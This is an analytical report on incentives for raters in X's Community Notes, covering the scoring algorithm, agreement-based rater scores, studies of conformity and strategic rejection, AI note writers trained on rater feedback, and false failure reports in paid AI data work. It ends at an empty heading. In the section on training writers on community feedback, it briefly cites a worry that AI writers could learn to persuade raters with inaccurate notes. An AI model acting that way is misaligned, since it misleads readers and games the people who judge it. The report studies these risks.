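In Community Notes, a fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X displays a note if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. In September 2022, the program changed raters' incentives. It began scoring volunteers on how often they agreed with the final verdict, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. The program has published the ratings from before and after the change.

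These volunteers are unpaid, but they have an incentive to agree because it can earn them the right to write notes. The change is therefore a rare example of consensus-based auditing in practice.

### How ratings decide what happens to a note

The program counts a Helpful rating as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of its scoring model, which treats the rating that rater u gives to note n as a sum:

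rating = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

- μ is a global mean, which absorbs how favorable ratings are overall.
- h_u is the rater intercept. It absorbs a rater's general generosity or harshness.
- f_u × g_n is the rater's factor multiplied by the note's factor. It absorbs approval or disapproval that comes from sharing or opposing the note's viewpoint.
- i_n is the note intercept, which absorbs how much better or worse the note does than the other terms predict.

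The algorithm finds the values that best fit the ratings, without using data on anyone's politics. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the LessWrong forum, the resulting factors run roughly from left to right. The fit penalizes large values, especially large intercepts, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible. Under the basic rule, X displays notes with an intercept of at least 0.4 and labels those below −0.05 Not Helpful. It keeps notes in between hidden while it collects more ratings.

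Suppose ten people rate a note. Eight have a factor of 0.5 and two have a factor of −0.5. The global mean is 0.5 and all the rater intercepts are zero. Ignoring the penalty on large values, the model gives these results:

| The eight raters | The two raters | Note factor | Note intercept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Helpful | Both Helpful | 0 | 0.50 | Displayed |
| Seven Helpful, one Not Helpful | Both Helpful | −0.125 | 0.44 | Displayed |
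| All Helpful | One Helpful, one Not Helpful | 0.5 | 0.25 | Hidden |
| All Helpful | Both Not Helpful | 1 | 0 | Hidden |

In the second and third rows, nine of the ten raters find the note helpful, but the note survives only if the one rejection comes from the larger group. The algorithm relies heavily on raters in the minority, because only they can show that a note appeals to both sides. If they start reporting what they expect the majority to say, the algorithm will count their conformity as agreement between people with different views.

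*Community Notes by X* points out that blocking a note is also easier than getting one displayed. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) fed simulated ratings to X's published algorithm and found that it suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram users organizing to get displayed notes hidden again. They wanted to control what X displayed rather than protect their standing as raters. The trade publication Social Media Today saw scoring contributors by agreement as a way to keep out people with an agenda.

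### Rating Impact and the rater score

Rating Impact, the score introduced in September 2022, rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and need a Rating Impact of at least 5 before they can write their own. Writers have a separate Writing Impact score, and they lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five ended up Not Helpful.

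Another score determines whether a contributor's ratings count at all. A 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the program's documentation, gives the formula as

rater score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings the contributor has made, and s is the number of those that matched the note's final status. A valid rating must be made within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes the rating data after that. The note must eventually be found Helpful or Not Helpful, and the rating must come before the note first receives either status. If a note later switches from one status to the other, ratings made before the latest switch are valid too. These rules stop people from raising their scores by copying known verdicts.

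The letter h is the number of notes that the contributor rated Helpful and that raters with different viewpoints strongly agreed were harassment or abuse, even if the contributor's rating wasn't valid. With any other wrong approval, the contributor only misses a match, as with a wrong rejection.

If a contributor's score is below 0.66, the algorithm leaves out their ratings when it scores notes a second time to settle their final status. A copy of the scoring code from August 2025 still contains this rule, with a penalty that depends on how abusive raters found the note. The penalty starts at 10 for approving a note with a harassment score of 2.0 and grows in proportion to that score, so approving a note with a score of 3.0 carries a penalty of 15. Notes with lower harassment scores and ratings of Somewhat Helpful don't trigger it.

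A rater who has made 40 valid ratings, 32 of which matched the final status, has a score of 32/40 = 0.80, and their opinions count. If the rater also gave a Helpful rating to one note with a harassment score of 2.0, the score drops to (32 − 10)/40 = 0.55, and their opinions no longer count. Ten more wrong rejections in place of correct ratings would have lowered the score by the same amount.

This penalty gives raters a strong incentive to strategically reject notes that might look abusive. Suppose a rater thinks that a note will end up either Helpful or Not Helpful with a harassment score of 2.0. The rater loses one match by wrongly rejecting it, but loses one match and incurs the penalty of 10 by wrongly approving it. By the threshold formula for unequal penalties, the rater should choose Helpful only when at least 11/12, or about 92%, sure that the note will end up Helpful. A rater who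 is 85% sure thinks the note is probably good but still does better by rejecting it.

For ordinary notes, raters have an incentive to predict the verdict, as they do under pay for agreement. *Community Notes by X* objects that the program also asks people for their own opinion. Notes that never receive a verdict don't affect the score, so the incentive depends on whether the notes that do receive one mostly end up Helpful or Not Helpful.

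Contributors can also protect their score by skipping notes. Someone with a score of 0.80 will, on average, lower it by rating a note if they have less than an 80% chance of predicting its verdict. They therefore have reason to avoid contested topics, even when they have a clear opinion.

### What changed after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues used the public record of ratings to compare raters' behavior before and after October 1, 2022. X doesn't publish the rater and note factors, so the researchers reconstructed the factors for each week by running X's open-source code on all ratings up to that point.

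In their most direct test, the researchers compared ratings by 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the cutoff. For each rating between August 2022 and January 2023, they multiplied the rater's factor by the note's factor to measure how well their viewpoints matched. They calculated the rank correlation between this match and the rating. A correlation of 1 would mean that better-matched notes always got higher ratings, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The correlation fell from 0.792 before the cutoff to 0.525 after it. When they randomly reassigned ratings to the two periods, they rarely got such a large drop (p = 0.004).

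A weaker correlation could mean that people rejected more notes from their own side, approved more from the other side, or both. A regression on the same ratings helps distinguish these possibilities. When a note's viewpoint match with the rater is 0.3, the predicted rating falls from 0.91 before the cutoff to 0.67 after it. When the match is −0.3, the predicted rating rises from 0.08 to 0.16. So raters seem to have become harsher towards notes they would once have liked, and only slightly kinder to the rest.

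This is the closest the study comes to evidence of strategic rejection, but it still falls well short. The difference between the two changes comes from an overall fall of 0.08 in ratings, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.02. Nobody recorded what the raters privately thought. The regression also pools raters from both sides, so it can't show whether people rejected notes specifically when they expected the consensus to reject them.

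#### Raters moving towards the majority

The share of all raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which minority raters adjust their ratings to match the verdict they expect.

New members could also have changed the balance, so the researchers compared people who were active before October 2022 with people who joined in the following three months. Between October and January, the minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% in the earlier group, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among the newcomers. The average shift differed statistically significantly between the two groups (p < 0.001). With the 2025 version of X's code in place of the 2022 version, the earlier group's minority share fell by 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

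The conformity explanation doesn't easily account for the newcomers. They had to earn a Rating Impact of 5 before they could write notes, so they had at least as much reason to side with the majority as existing members did. Yet half of them were on the minority side. They may have held different views from the earlier members, in which case comparing the two groups gives weaker evidence of the rule's effect.

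New members can also change other people's factors. A factor describes a rater's position relative to everyone else, and the algorithm recalculates it as ratings come in, so someone who rates exactly as before can still move along the scale when the pool changes. Tracking the same 1,202 people doesn't fully remove this problem.

#### Avoiding controversial notes

Conformity may also affect which notes people rate. Alimohammadi and colleagues labelled topics such as US politics, the war in Ukraine and COVID-19 as controversial, and topics such as sports and space as uncontroversial. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much an outcome changed in two groups so that any change common to both cancels out.

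| Outcome | Comparison | Difference in change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, first 12 weeks | Uncontroversial minus controversial topics | +8.8 points | 1.5 to 16.1 |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, weeks 13 to 26 | Uncontroversial minus controversial topics | +11.9 points | 3.1 to 20.6 |
| Share of a person's ratings spent on controversial notes | Minority minus other raters | −7.5 points | −14.3 to −0.8 |

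The last row is the most informative about incentives because it compares raters rather than topics. It covers 1,052 people who were active before the change. Minority raters rated fewer controversial notes but didn't rate less overall, which is how people would behave if they wanted to protect a score. In a paid project where raters can skip items, the same behavior would leave gaps in the preference data instead of false labels. Raters who can't skip have to either risk disagreeing with other raters or report something they don't believe.

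The results for notes are harder to interpret because Community Notes loosened its definition of helpfulness at about the same time. The share of first notes that became Helpful rose for both kinds of topic, from about 6% to 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for the others. A difference-in-differences comparison removes the effect of the looser standard only if it raised both shares equally. But more of the uncontroversial notes had probably fallen just short of the old standard, since both sides could agree on them, so the change in standard may have widened the gap by itself.

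Sorting notes by topic is also error-prone. The researchers' main classifier, which uses keywords, left 64% of notes without a topic. It agreed with a language model on only 11% of the notes both classified, while two language-model classifiers agreed with each other on 75%. The gap between controversial and uncontroversial notes widened whichever method the researchers used. It also widened when they ignored topics and defined controversial notes as those with the most extreme factors.

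#### Other things that changed that autumn

Five days after the study's cutoff, Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States, so ratings affected what far more people saw. Elon Musk bought the company at the end of that month. Either event could have changed who rated, what they rated and how seriously they took it.

The timing of the rule is also uncertain. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the threshold of 5 as a requirement for new contributors and say the rollout was complete in January 2023. Techyes' *Twitter community notes restriction rating impact content moderation* (2022), dated December 21, warned users that they would lose the right to write notes unless they rated actively and wrote good ones. If existing contributors first faced this threat in December, it can explain changes in October and November only if they expected it.

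Raters may already have been under some pressure to agree in the earlier period. The documentation has separate rules for valid ratings on notes created before and after May 18, 2022, which suggests that the program already scored raters in some form that spring. If so, the comparison measures the effect of adding a new reward for agreement to an existing one, not the effect of introducing consensus-based auditing for the first time.

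People wrote all the notes in the study, so it cannot show how raters under the same pressure would treat text they believed came from an AI. It is still valuable because it covers people who used a real system for months. Several measures changed in the direction we would expect if raters were responding to being scored on agreement, but that doesn't establish how much of the change the score caused.

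### When conformity becomes rejection

Alimohammadi and colleagues also offer a model of how a rater might balance honesty against agreement. The rater has a private opinion of a note and a forecast of the consensus. They lose something by departing from either, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. The best report is then a weighted average:

report = ρ × private opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

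where ρ is the weight the rater gives to their own opinion. The model assumes that ρ is lower for more controversial notes.

For example, suppose a positive report becomes a rating of Helpful and a negative one becomes Not Helpful. A rater privately values a note at 0.6 but expects the consensus to be −0.8. If ρ is 0.7, the report is 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18, and the rater honestly chooses Helpful. If ρ falls to 0.5, the report is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and the rater chooses Not Helpful despite liking the note.

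The same rater approves a note they think is bad if they expect the consensus to be approval. Conformity therefore leads raters to strategically reject notes only when they expect the consensus to be rejection, just as when raters are paid to agree.

If everyone reports honestly, the model recovers each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the estimate stays wrong for at least some notes, however much data the platform collects. Conformity can also make the minority look smaller, even if nobody's views have changed, because raters with mild minority views can appear to belong to the majority. Suppose the average rater factor is 0.2, the majority is on the positive side, and conformity makes each rater's estimated factor an equal mix of their true factor and the average. A rater whose true factor is −0.1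 then gets an estimate of 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is on the majority's side.

The model fits the falling minority share better than it fits the rise in prediction error. After the cutoff, X's algorithm predicted the following week's ratings less accurately, with an average squared error 76% higher. Alimohammadi and colleagues count this as a sign of strategic behavior, but raters who all aim at the same expected verdict should usually be easier to predict. If a rater gives equal weight to their own opinion and an equally noisy forecast, the random part of their rating has half its former variance. For that variance to rise by 76% instead, the forecasts would need about six times the variance of the opinions. New raters and new kinds of notes seem more likely to have caused most of the increase.

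### Weighting raters by their predictability

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent they are instead of by how often they agree with the verdict. Their method first fits the usual scoring model and calculates each rating's residual, the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. It then weights each rater by 1 divided by the average of their squared residuals and refits the model with those weights. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2 gets a weight of 25, while one whose ratings differ by 0.4 gets 6.25.

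A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight under this method, because the rater's factor accounts for their viewpoint. The researchers tested it on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using each week's estimates to predict the next week's ratings. Compared with X's algorithm, the mean absolute residual was 5.73% lower and the median was 27.99% lower, so the method improved typical predictions much more than it reduced the largest errors.

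Better predictions of ratings don't necessarily mean better verdicts on notes, though, because raters who all reject the same good notes for the same reason are very predictable.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also want the algorithm to distinguish between raters. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, they object that it gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They aim for a version that needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate.

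#### A rater who always rejects

Weights based on residuals, like a bonus for consistency, can favor someone who rejects everything. Suppose a rater marks every note Not Helpful without reading it. The rater intercept absorbs this harshness, so the residuals reflect only how much the notes differ from one another. If the note intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to viewpoint, this rater's weight is 1/0.2² = 25. An honest rater whose ratings vary around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.3 gets a weight of 1/0.3² ≈ 11, less than half as much.

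The rater intercept removes most of a rater's general harshness, so a harsh rater does little to lower scores across the board. But giving every note the same rating makes good and bad notes look more alike, which can pull a good note's score below 0.4. A developer who applied the weights to accept/reject labels without also fitting rater intercepts would give the extra influence to labels that lower every output's score.

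X's agreement score would sometimes catch a rater who rejects every note. If 70% of the notes that get a verdict are found Helpful, this rater matches the verdict only 30% of the time and falls far below the 0.66 cutoff. If 70% are found Not Helpful, the rater scores 0.70 and passes.

Residual weighting only sometimes penalizes a rater who rejects certain kinds of notes. Suppose an otherwise honest rater has a weight of 25 but starts marking down the 20% of notes that admit uncertainty, by 0.6 each. If nobody else does this and the trait is unrelated to viewpoint, the rater's weight falls to about 10. If the trait goes with one political side, the rater's factor can absorb the rejections, and the rater looks like an ordinary partisan. If every rater marks these notes down, the note intercepts absorb the change, so the notes get lower scores and everyone keeps their weight.

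Raters might still conform to gain influence under the new method. In the model of conformity above, an honest rater with a weight of 11 could double it by averaging their own opinion with an equally noisy forecast of the consensus, if the fitted model captures that consensus. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates when everyone reports honestly, but leave open whether the weights would encourage honesty.

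## How human raters treat AI-written notes that also train models

In September 2025, X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes. These are programs that pick posts, research them and propose notes. People still do all the rating, and AI notes need the same support as any others before X displays them. But SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes and develops the Grok models, also trains a note-writing model on what people have found helpful. Ratings therefore affect both whether X displays a note and what the model writes next.

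### A reward based on people who usually disagree

Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group that includes X staff, proposed this kind of training in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They call it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It adapts RLHF, which in their view often relies on simple pairwise choices by a small group of labelers. RLCF would work in four steps:

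1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note.
2. Use it to predict their ratings of a new draft.
3. Combine the predictions into an expected note intercept, the score that Community Notes uses to measure support across viewpoints.
4. Train the writer to produce drafts with higher expected intercepts.

Because the intercept depends so heavily on raters in the minority, this reward can give them a lot of influence over the writer. Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint factor of 0.5 and the other 20% have a factor of −0.5. The global mean is 0.5, and the reward model predicts that both groups will give a draft an average rating of 0.95. Ignoring the penalty on large values, the draft's expected intercept is 0.45, above the display threshold of 0.4. If the smaller group starts rejecting more notes of this kind and its predicted rating falls to 0.75, the average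 across all raters falls only to 0.91, but the intercept falls to 0.35. The writer then learns to avoid such notes, whether the smaller group dislikes them or is rejecting them strategically.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize this reward would settle on a safe, bland style, and they suggest rewarding novelty as well. They also worry that AI writers could learn to persuade raters with inaccurate notes, or could produce more notes than people can rate. Strategic rejection, which they don't list as a risk, could make the notes even blander by teaching the model to avoid anything one side might reject.

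### The Community Writer

SpaceXAI's Community Writer is the largest AI writer on the platform. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, though its notes received only 22% of ratings.

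Two models write the drafts. One is a general version of Grok, and the other is CN Grok, which SpaceXAI gave extra training on Community Notes data. Several other parts of the system also learn from raters:

| Part | What it takes from raters | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | Data on what people found helpful | Writes drafts |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Community Notes data | Blocks drafts that seem unlikely to reach Helpful status |
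| Recent Context Rejector | The writer's latest 100 successes and latest 100 failures | Blocks drafts that repeat recent mistakes |
| Deletion Model | Ratings as they arrive, with raters' reasons and viewpoints | Withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed |

Miller and colleagues do not describe CN Grok's reward, so it is unclear how closely its training follows the RLCF proposal.

The filters also limit what the company can learn from raters. In the largest feed of posts, the models drafted notes on 76,787 posts, but the system submitted notes on only 8,981 (about 12%). If raters unfairly reject one kind of note and the filters learn to block it, raters will see few new examples of it. The company then has little chance of discovering that the notes were good or that raters have changed their minds.

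Ratings also determine how many notes an AI writer can submit. X calculates a hit rate by subtracting the number of notes found Not Helpful from the number found Helpful and dividing by all the notes counted. An established writer with a hit rate of 15% can submit 200 notes a day. If one more note in every hundred stays undecided instead of being found Helpful, the hit rate falls to 14% and the limit to 170. If that note is found Not Helpful, the limit falls to 140. This gives developers another reason to avoid notes that people might reject, even notes the developers think are right.

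### When three or four ratings are enough

A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach Helpful status and at least five to be found Not Helpful. The Deletion Model checks for new ratings every 60 seconds and can delete a note after only three or four if it predicts with enough confidence that the note will fail. The required confidence is lower from the fifth rating onwards.

We can infer that early deletion gives the first few rejections more weight, because later raters never see the deleted note and so cannot outvote them. Miller and colleagues do not measure this effect.

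Suppose, for simplicity, that the model deletes a note whenever its first three raters all reject it. If each rater has a 20% chance of rejecting the note, the chance of deletion is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If strategic rejection raises each rater's chance to 30%, the chance of deletion rises to 2.7%. A rejection rate 1.5 times as high causes more than three times as many deletions. The real model also takes into account raters' viewpoints and the reasons they select, such as poor sources.

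Early deletions can also affect later notes. The Recent Context Rejector includes deleted notes among its examples of failure, so a few ratings on one note can help block similar drafts. Miller and colleagues do not explain whether ratings on deleted notes count towards a contributor's reputation score. If they don't count, a contributor who wrongly rejects a note may face no penalty, because the deletion prevents the verdict that would have exposed the mistake.

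The case for early deletion is that volunteers have limited time. Among notes that never reached a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, so the effort spent on them was largely wasted. SpaceXAI could estimate how many deleted notes would have become Helpful by keeping a random 5% of the notes the model would delete and tracking their ratings. The company already randomizes another part of the system by submitting a second AI note on 10% of eligible posts.

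### Whether raters reject notes because an AI wrote them

X labels AI notes on the rating form, so raters know when a note is AI-written. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested how raters respond to these notes. The study's AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

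The AI notes were less likely than the human notes to reach either Helpful or Not Helpful status. Of the AI notes, 13.07% reached Helpful status and 1.12% ended up Not Helpful, compared with 18.02% and 4.13% of the human notes.

The AI notes had less time to collect ratings because X made a post available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, a late note can miss Helpful status even if everyone who rates it likes it. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes became Helpful, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

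Individual ratings were more favorable to the AI. The table shows the average share of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings that notes received from each group of raters.

| Raters | Helpful, AI notes | Helpful, human notes | Not Helpful, AI notes | Not Helpful, human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

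Li and Bakker also recalculated notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged the AI and human notes. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a small but statistically significant advantage. In a separate comparison of pairs of notes on the same post, people gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

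These results make it unlikely that most raters reject AI notes on principle, but some groups may still do so. In Li and Bakker's main regression, the AI notes' rating advantage is 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f², where f is the rater's viewpoint factor. The advantage is 0.104 for a rater at the center and disappears at f ≈ 0.55 on the right and f ≈ −1.0 on the left. At f = 0.8, the predicted rating is about 0.09 lower for an AI note than for a human one. The curve may fit the extremes poorly, but it shows that the average could favor AI notes even if one group rejects them more often.

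The comparison also can't rule out a smaller bias among the other raters. Li and Bakker's AI writer checked its drafts with a classifier that X had trained on past ratings and verdicts, and dropped those that scored poorly. If the AI notes were much better than the human ones, raters could have marked them down for being AI-written and still preferred them.

Raters' reasons are similarly ambiguous. When people gave a note less than full approval, they were more likely to call it unnecessary if an AI had written it (36.6%, versus 25.7% for human notes on the same posts). Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim, which is a good reason to reject a note. But someone who objected to AI notes in general could also call them unnecessary.

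Some raters may object to the company X rather than to AI. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. A rater who distrusts X might reject notes from those writers but accept notes from an independent developer's AI writer.

### Raters who say that they object to AI

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which let raters explain their objections. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. They found that contributors objected to the use of AI in Community Notes in 4.8% of suggestions, challenged claims in 40.1%, and discussed whether the post needed a note in 21.4%.

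This is direct evidence that some participants object to AI as such, but the figure covers only people who wrote suggestions. Other objectors may have rejected the notes without comment or declined to take part. Even when someone states an objection to AI, their rejection of a note is strategic only if they find the note helpful and reject it to discourage X from using AI.

De and colleagues found that the last version of a collaborative note scored higher on average than the first. They conclude that human feedback improves the notes, but two other factors could explain some of the gain. Only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, so later versions had largely different raters. Grok also replaces notes more readily if they have been found Not Helpful. Some of those notes probably had unusually harsh early raters, and their replacements would tend to score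 higher even if the text were no better.

Revisions that followed a challenge to a claim were associated with an extra gain of 0.085 in a note's score, while revisions suggested by people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller gains. This analysis covered only 285 revisions and doesn't establish cause.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. This gap could have arisen without strategic rejection. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, half the number a note generally needs to reach Helpful status. Their raters had more extreme viewpoints than other contributors and more experience, with an average of 936 past ratings compared with 252. Of these raters, 83.3% had earned the right to write notes. Some may have seen the AI as a rival, as reviewers in the art exhibition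 game saw other artists, but De and colleagues did not test whether people with competing notes rated more harshly.

### Ratings after a note appears

Raters may have more reason to reject a note once X displays it, because their ratings can then remove it from public view. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their Helpful status. The data end in July 2024, before X admitted AI writers, so they show how raters respond to visibility rather than to AI-written notes.

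Ratings arrived 39.3% faster immediately after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues also found that the number of positive ratings minus negative ones in each 15-minute period rose among people whose past ratings resembled the note writer's and fell among people whose past ratings opposed them. The researchers believe ideological or strategic rating explains the lost notes better than poor quality does.

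However, the difference can fall without anyone becoming harsher. If opponents submit ten ratings and reject the note in six of them, the difference is −2. If they submit twenty ratings after the note appears and reject it at the same rate, the difference is −4. The notes were also displayed when their ratings were favorable, so some would have slipped back below the threshold by chance. When Chuai and colleagues removed opponents' ratings and reran the scoring algorithm, the lost notes' scores rose substantially. This shows that opponents' ratings mattered, but the researchers acknowledge they can't separate individual bias, honest disagreement and coordination.

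These reversals make the timing of the label important for a model that learns from raters. A note that a developer would count as a success when it first appears could count as a failure if the developer waited to record the verdict.

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm suppressed helpful notes even when every rater was honest, especially when raters differed widely in generosity. A small minority who deliberately marked down good notes could also keep many of them hidden. Honest differences and deliberate rejection can therefore produce similar verdicts, so a hidden note is weak evidence of raters' motives. An AI writer trained on those verdicts would learn to avoid good notes in both cases. The simulations assume how raters behave, so they don't show how many real raters reject notes strategically.

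### Hiding who wrote the note

X could test whether the AI label itself causes rejections by hiding it from a random half of the raters. Both groups would judge the same text, so any consistent difference in their ratings would come from the label. If AI notes led human notes by ten points with labels and fifteen points without them, the label would be reducing their lead by five points. If the lead shrank when X hid the label, raters would be rating AI notes higher because of the label.

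The test would be feasible on a platform of this size. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in Helpful ratings from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 ratings per group, and more in practice because ratings of the same note are not independent.

Raters might still guess which notes came from an AI. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes averaged 35.8 words, compared with 26.9 for human notes, and cited more sources. Researchers could ask raters to guess whether an AI wrote each note after rating it, and check whether the label has a larger effect on notes whose authorship is hard to guess.

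If labeling notes as AI-written increased rejections, that would not prove the rejections were strategic. A rater who believes that AI notes often contain hidden errors has an honest reason to be more cautious with labeled notes. To test for strategy, researchers could truthfully tell some raters that their ratings would neither affect what X displays nor train an AI writer. If the label increased rejections mainly among raters whose ratings had consequences, that would be much better evidence of strategic rejection.

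Developers who pay for preference data could run a similar test. Their raters usually judge only AI outputs, so the developers would first need to mix in human-written answers of similar quality. They would then tell only half of the raters whether a person or an AI wrote each answer.

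## Records and worker accounts from paid AI data collection

Outsiders learn about paid raters' incentives mostly from the raters themselves, through journalists, essays and a union survey. These accounts can reveal a pay rule that makes rejection profitable, and occasionally a rater admits to giving dishonest ratings. They are poor evidence of how common dishonesty is, because people who talk to a journalist or answer a union's survey aren't a random sample of raters.

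### Pay that depends on the model failing

Raters have the most obvious reason to reject good outputs when they earn money only if a model gets something wrong. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes the work of a friend, R, who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI. R gave a model a question and its final answer, and the model generated reasoning meant to reach that answer. If the reasoning went wrong, R corrected the first faulty line and the model continued from there. It typically took up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. But if the model got the question right quickly, Outlier treated the question as too easy and paid R nothing for the time spent on it.

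Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but half the tasks it assigned were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equally long, the worker R averaged $37.50 an hour, or less if unpaid time is counted.

A former Outlier worker describes a similar rule in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Contractors on one project had two hours to make the AI "break" and earned nothing if it didn't.

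These rules are sensible because failures show a developer what to fix, and contractors who earn nothing from easy questions will write harder ones. But contractors can also earn money by reporting a failure that never happened. In R's job, a contractor could do this by supplying a wrong final answer, which no valid reasoning would reach, or by marking a sound line of reasoning as faulty. Other mathematicians had to approve each question and its answer, which should expose a wrong answer if they work through the problem. circe doesn't mention anyone checking the lines marked as faulty, and doesn't suggest that R ever cheated.

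Suppose a contractor has spent an hour on a question and the model solves it. Reporting this honestly earns nothing, but falsely reporting that the model failed earns $50 if the report passes review. If there is no penalty for being caught, lying pays on average however small the chance of success. If being caught costs the contractor $200 in lost future work, lying pays on average only when reviewers are more than 80% likely to miss it.

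The temptation to report a doubtful failure grows as the deadline approaches. A contractor who has found nothing after ten minutes can still hope to find a real failure, but five minutes before the end, reporting a doubtful one may be the only way to avoid losing two hours' pay, or $41 at the median wage of the independent contractors in the union's survey. Real failures also take longer to find as models improve, while false claims take no more work.

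### How many claimed failures survived a check

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports how often other people confirmed such claims. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to fool the language models of the time, which were far weaker than today's. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a statement that the passage made definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, depending on the label. The model then guessed the label. If its guess differed from the target, the system recorded a model failure and the task ended. Otherwise the worker tried again, with up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds.

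Two other people then judged each claimed failure, with a third to break ties. Writers earned a bonus only when these verifiers confirmed the failure.

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Verifiers confirmed the failure | Share of claimed failures not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 49% |

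A developer who trusted the writers would have counted almost twice as many failures as the verifiers confirmed.

Some of the unconfirmed claims may have been strategic. Writers earned no bonus for claims that verifiers rejected, but submitting a statement with the wrong label let them finish at once for the standard rate, instead of writing up to ten statements. Nie and colleagues could not know how many writers did this on purpose.

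Honest mistakes could explain the whole gap, though. Suppose writers accidentally mislabel 10% of their statements, and the model finds the correct label 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 statements, the model's label will differ from the writer's on about 90 of the 100 mislabelled ones, where the model is right, and on about 90 of the other 900, where the model is wrong. Writers would then claim about 180 model failures, half of them false, which is very close to the real figures.

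By the same arithmetic, the share of claimed failures that are false rises as the model improves. If the model finds the correct label 98% of the time and writers are as careful as before, they will report about 98 false failures and only 18 real ones. A developer who tests a strong model this way should therefore expect most claimed failures to be false, even if every contractor is honest.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Even on examples that had passed the check, individual verifiers disagreed with the writer's label about 15% of the time. If each verifier has a 15% chance of disagreeing with a correct label, at least two out of three will overrule it about 6% of the time, and an honest writer will lose the bonus for a real failure.

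Still, the check seems to have worked well. An expert examined 500 of the confirmed examples from each round and found that only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. Paying only for confirmed failures removes much of the reward for inventing them, unless an unconfirmed claim also ends the task early. It works less well if contractors can agree to approve one another's claims. According to circe, Outlier forbids workers to talk to each other on its platform, which would make such agreements harder.

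### A contractor who chose the worst output on purpose

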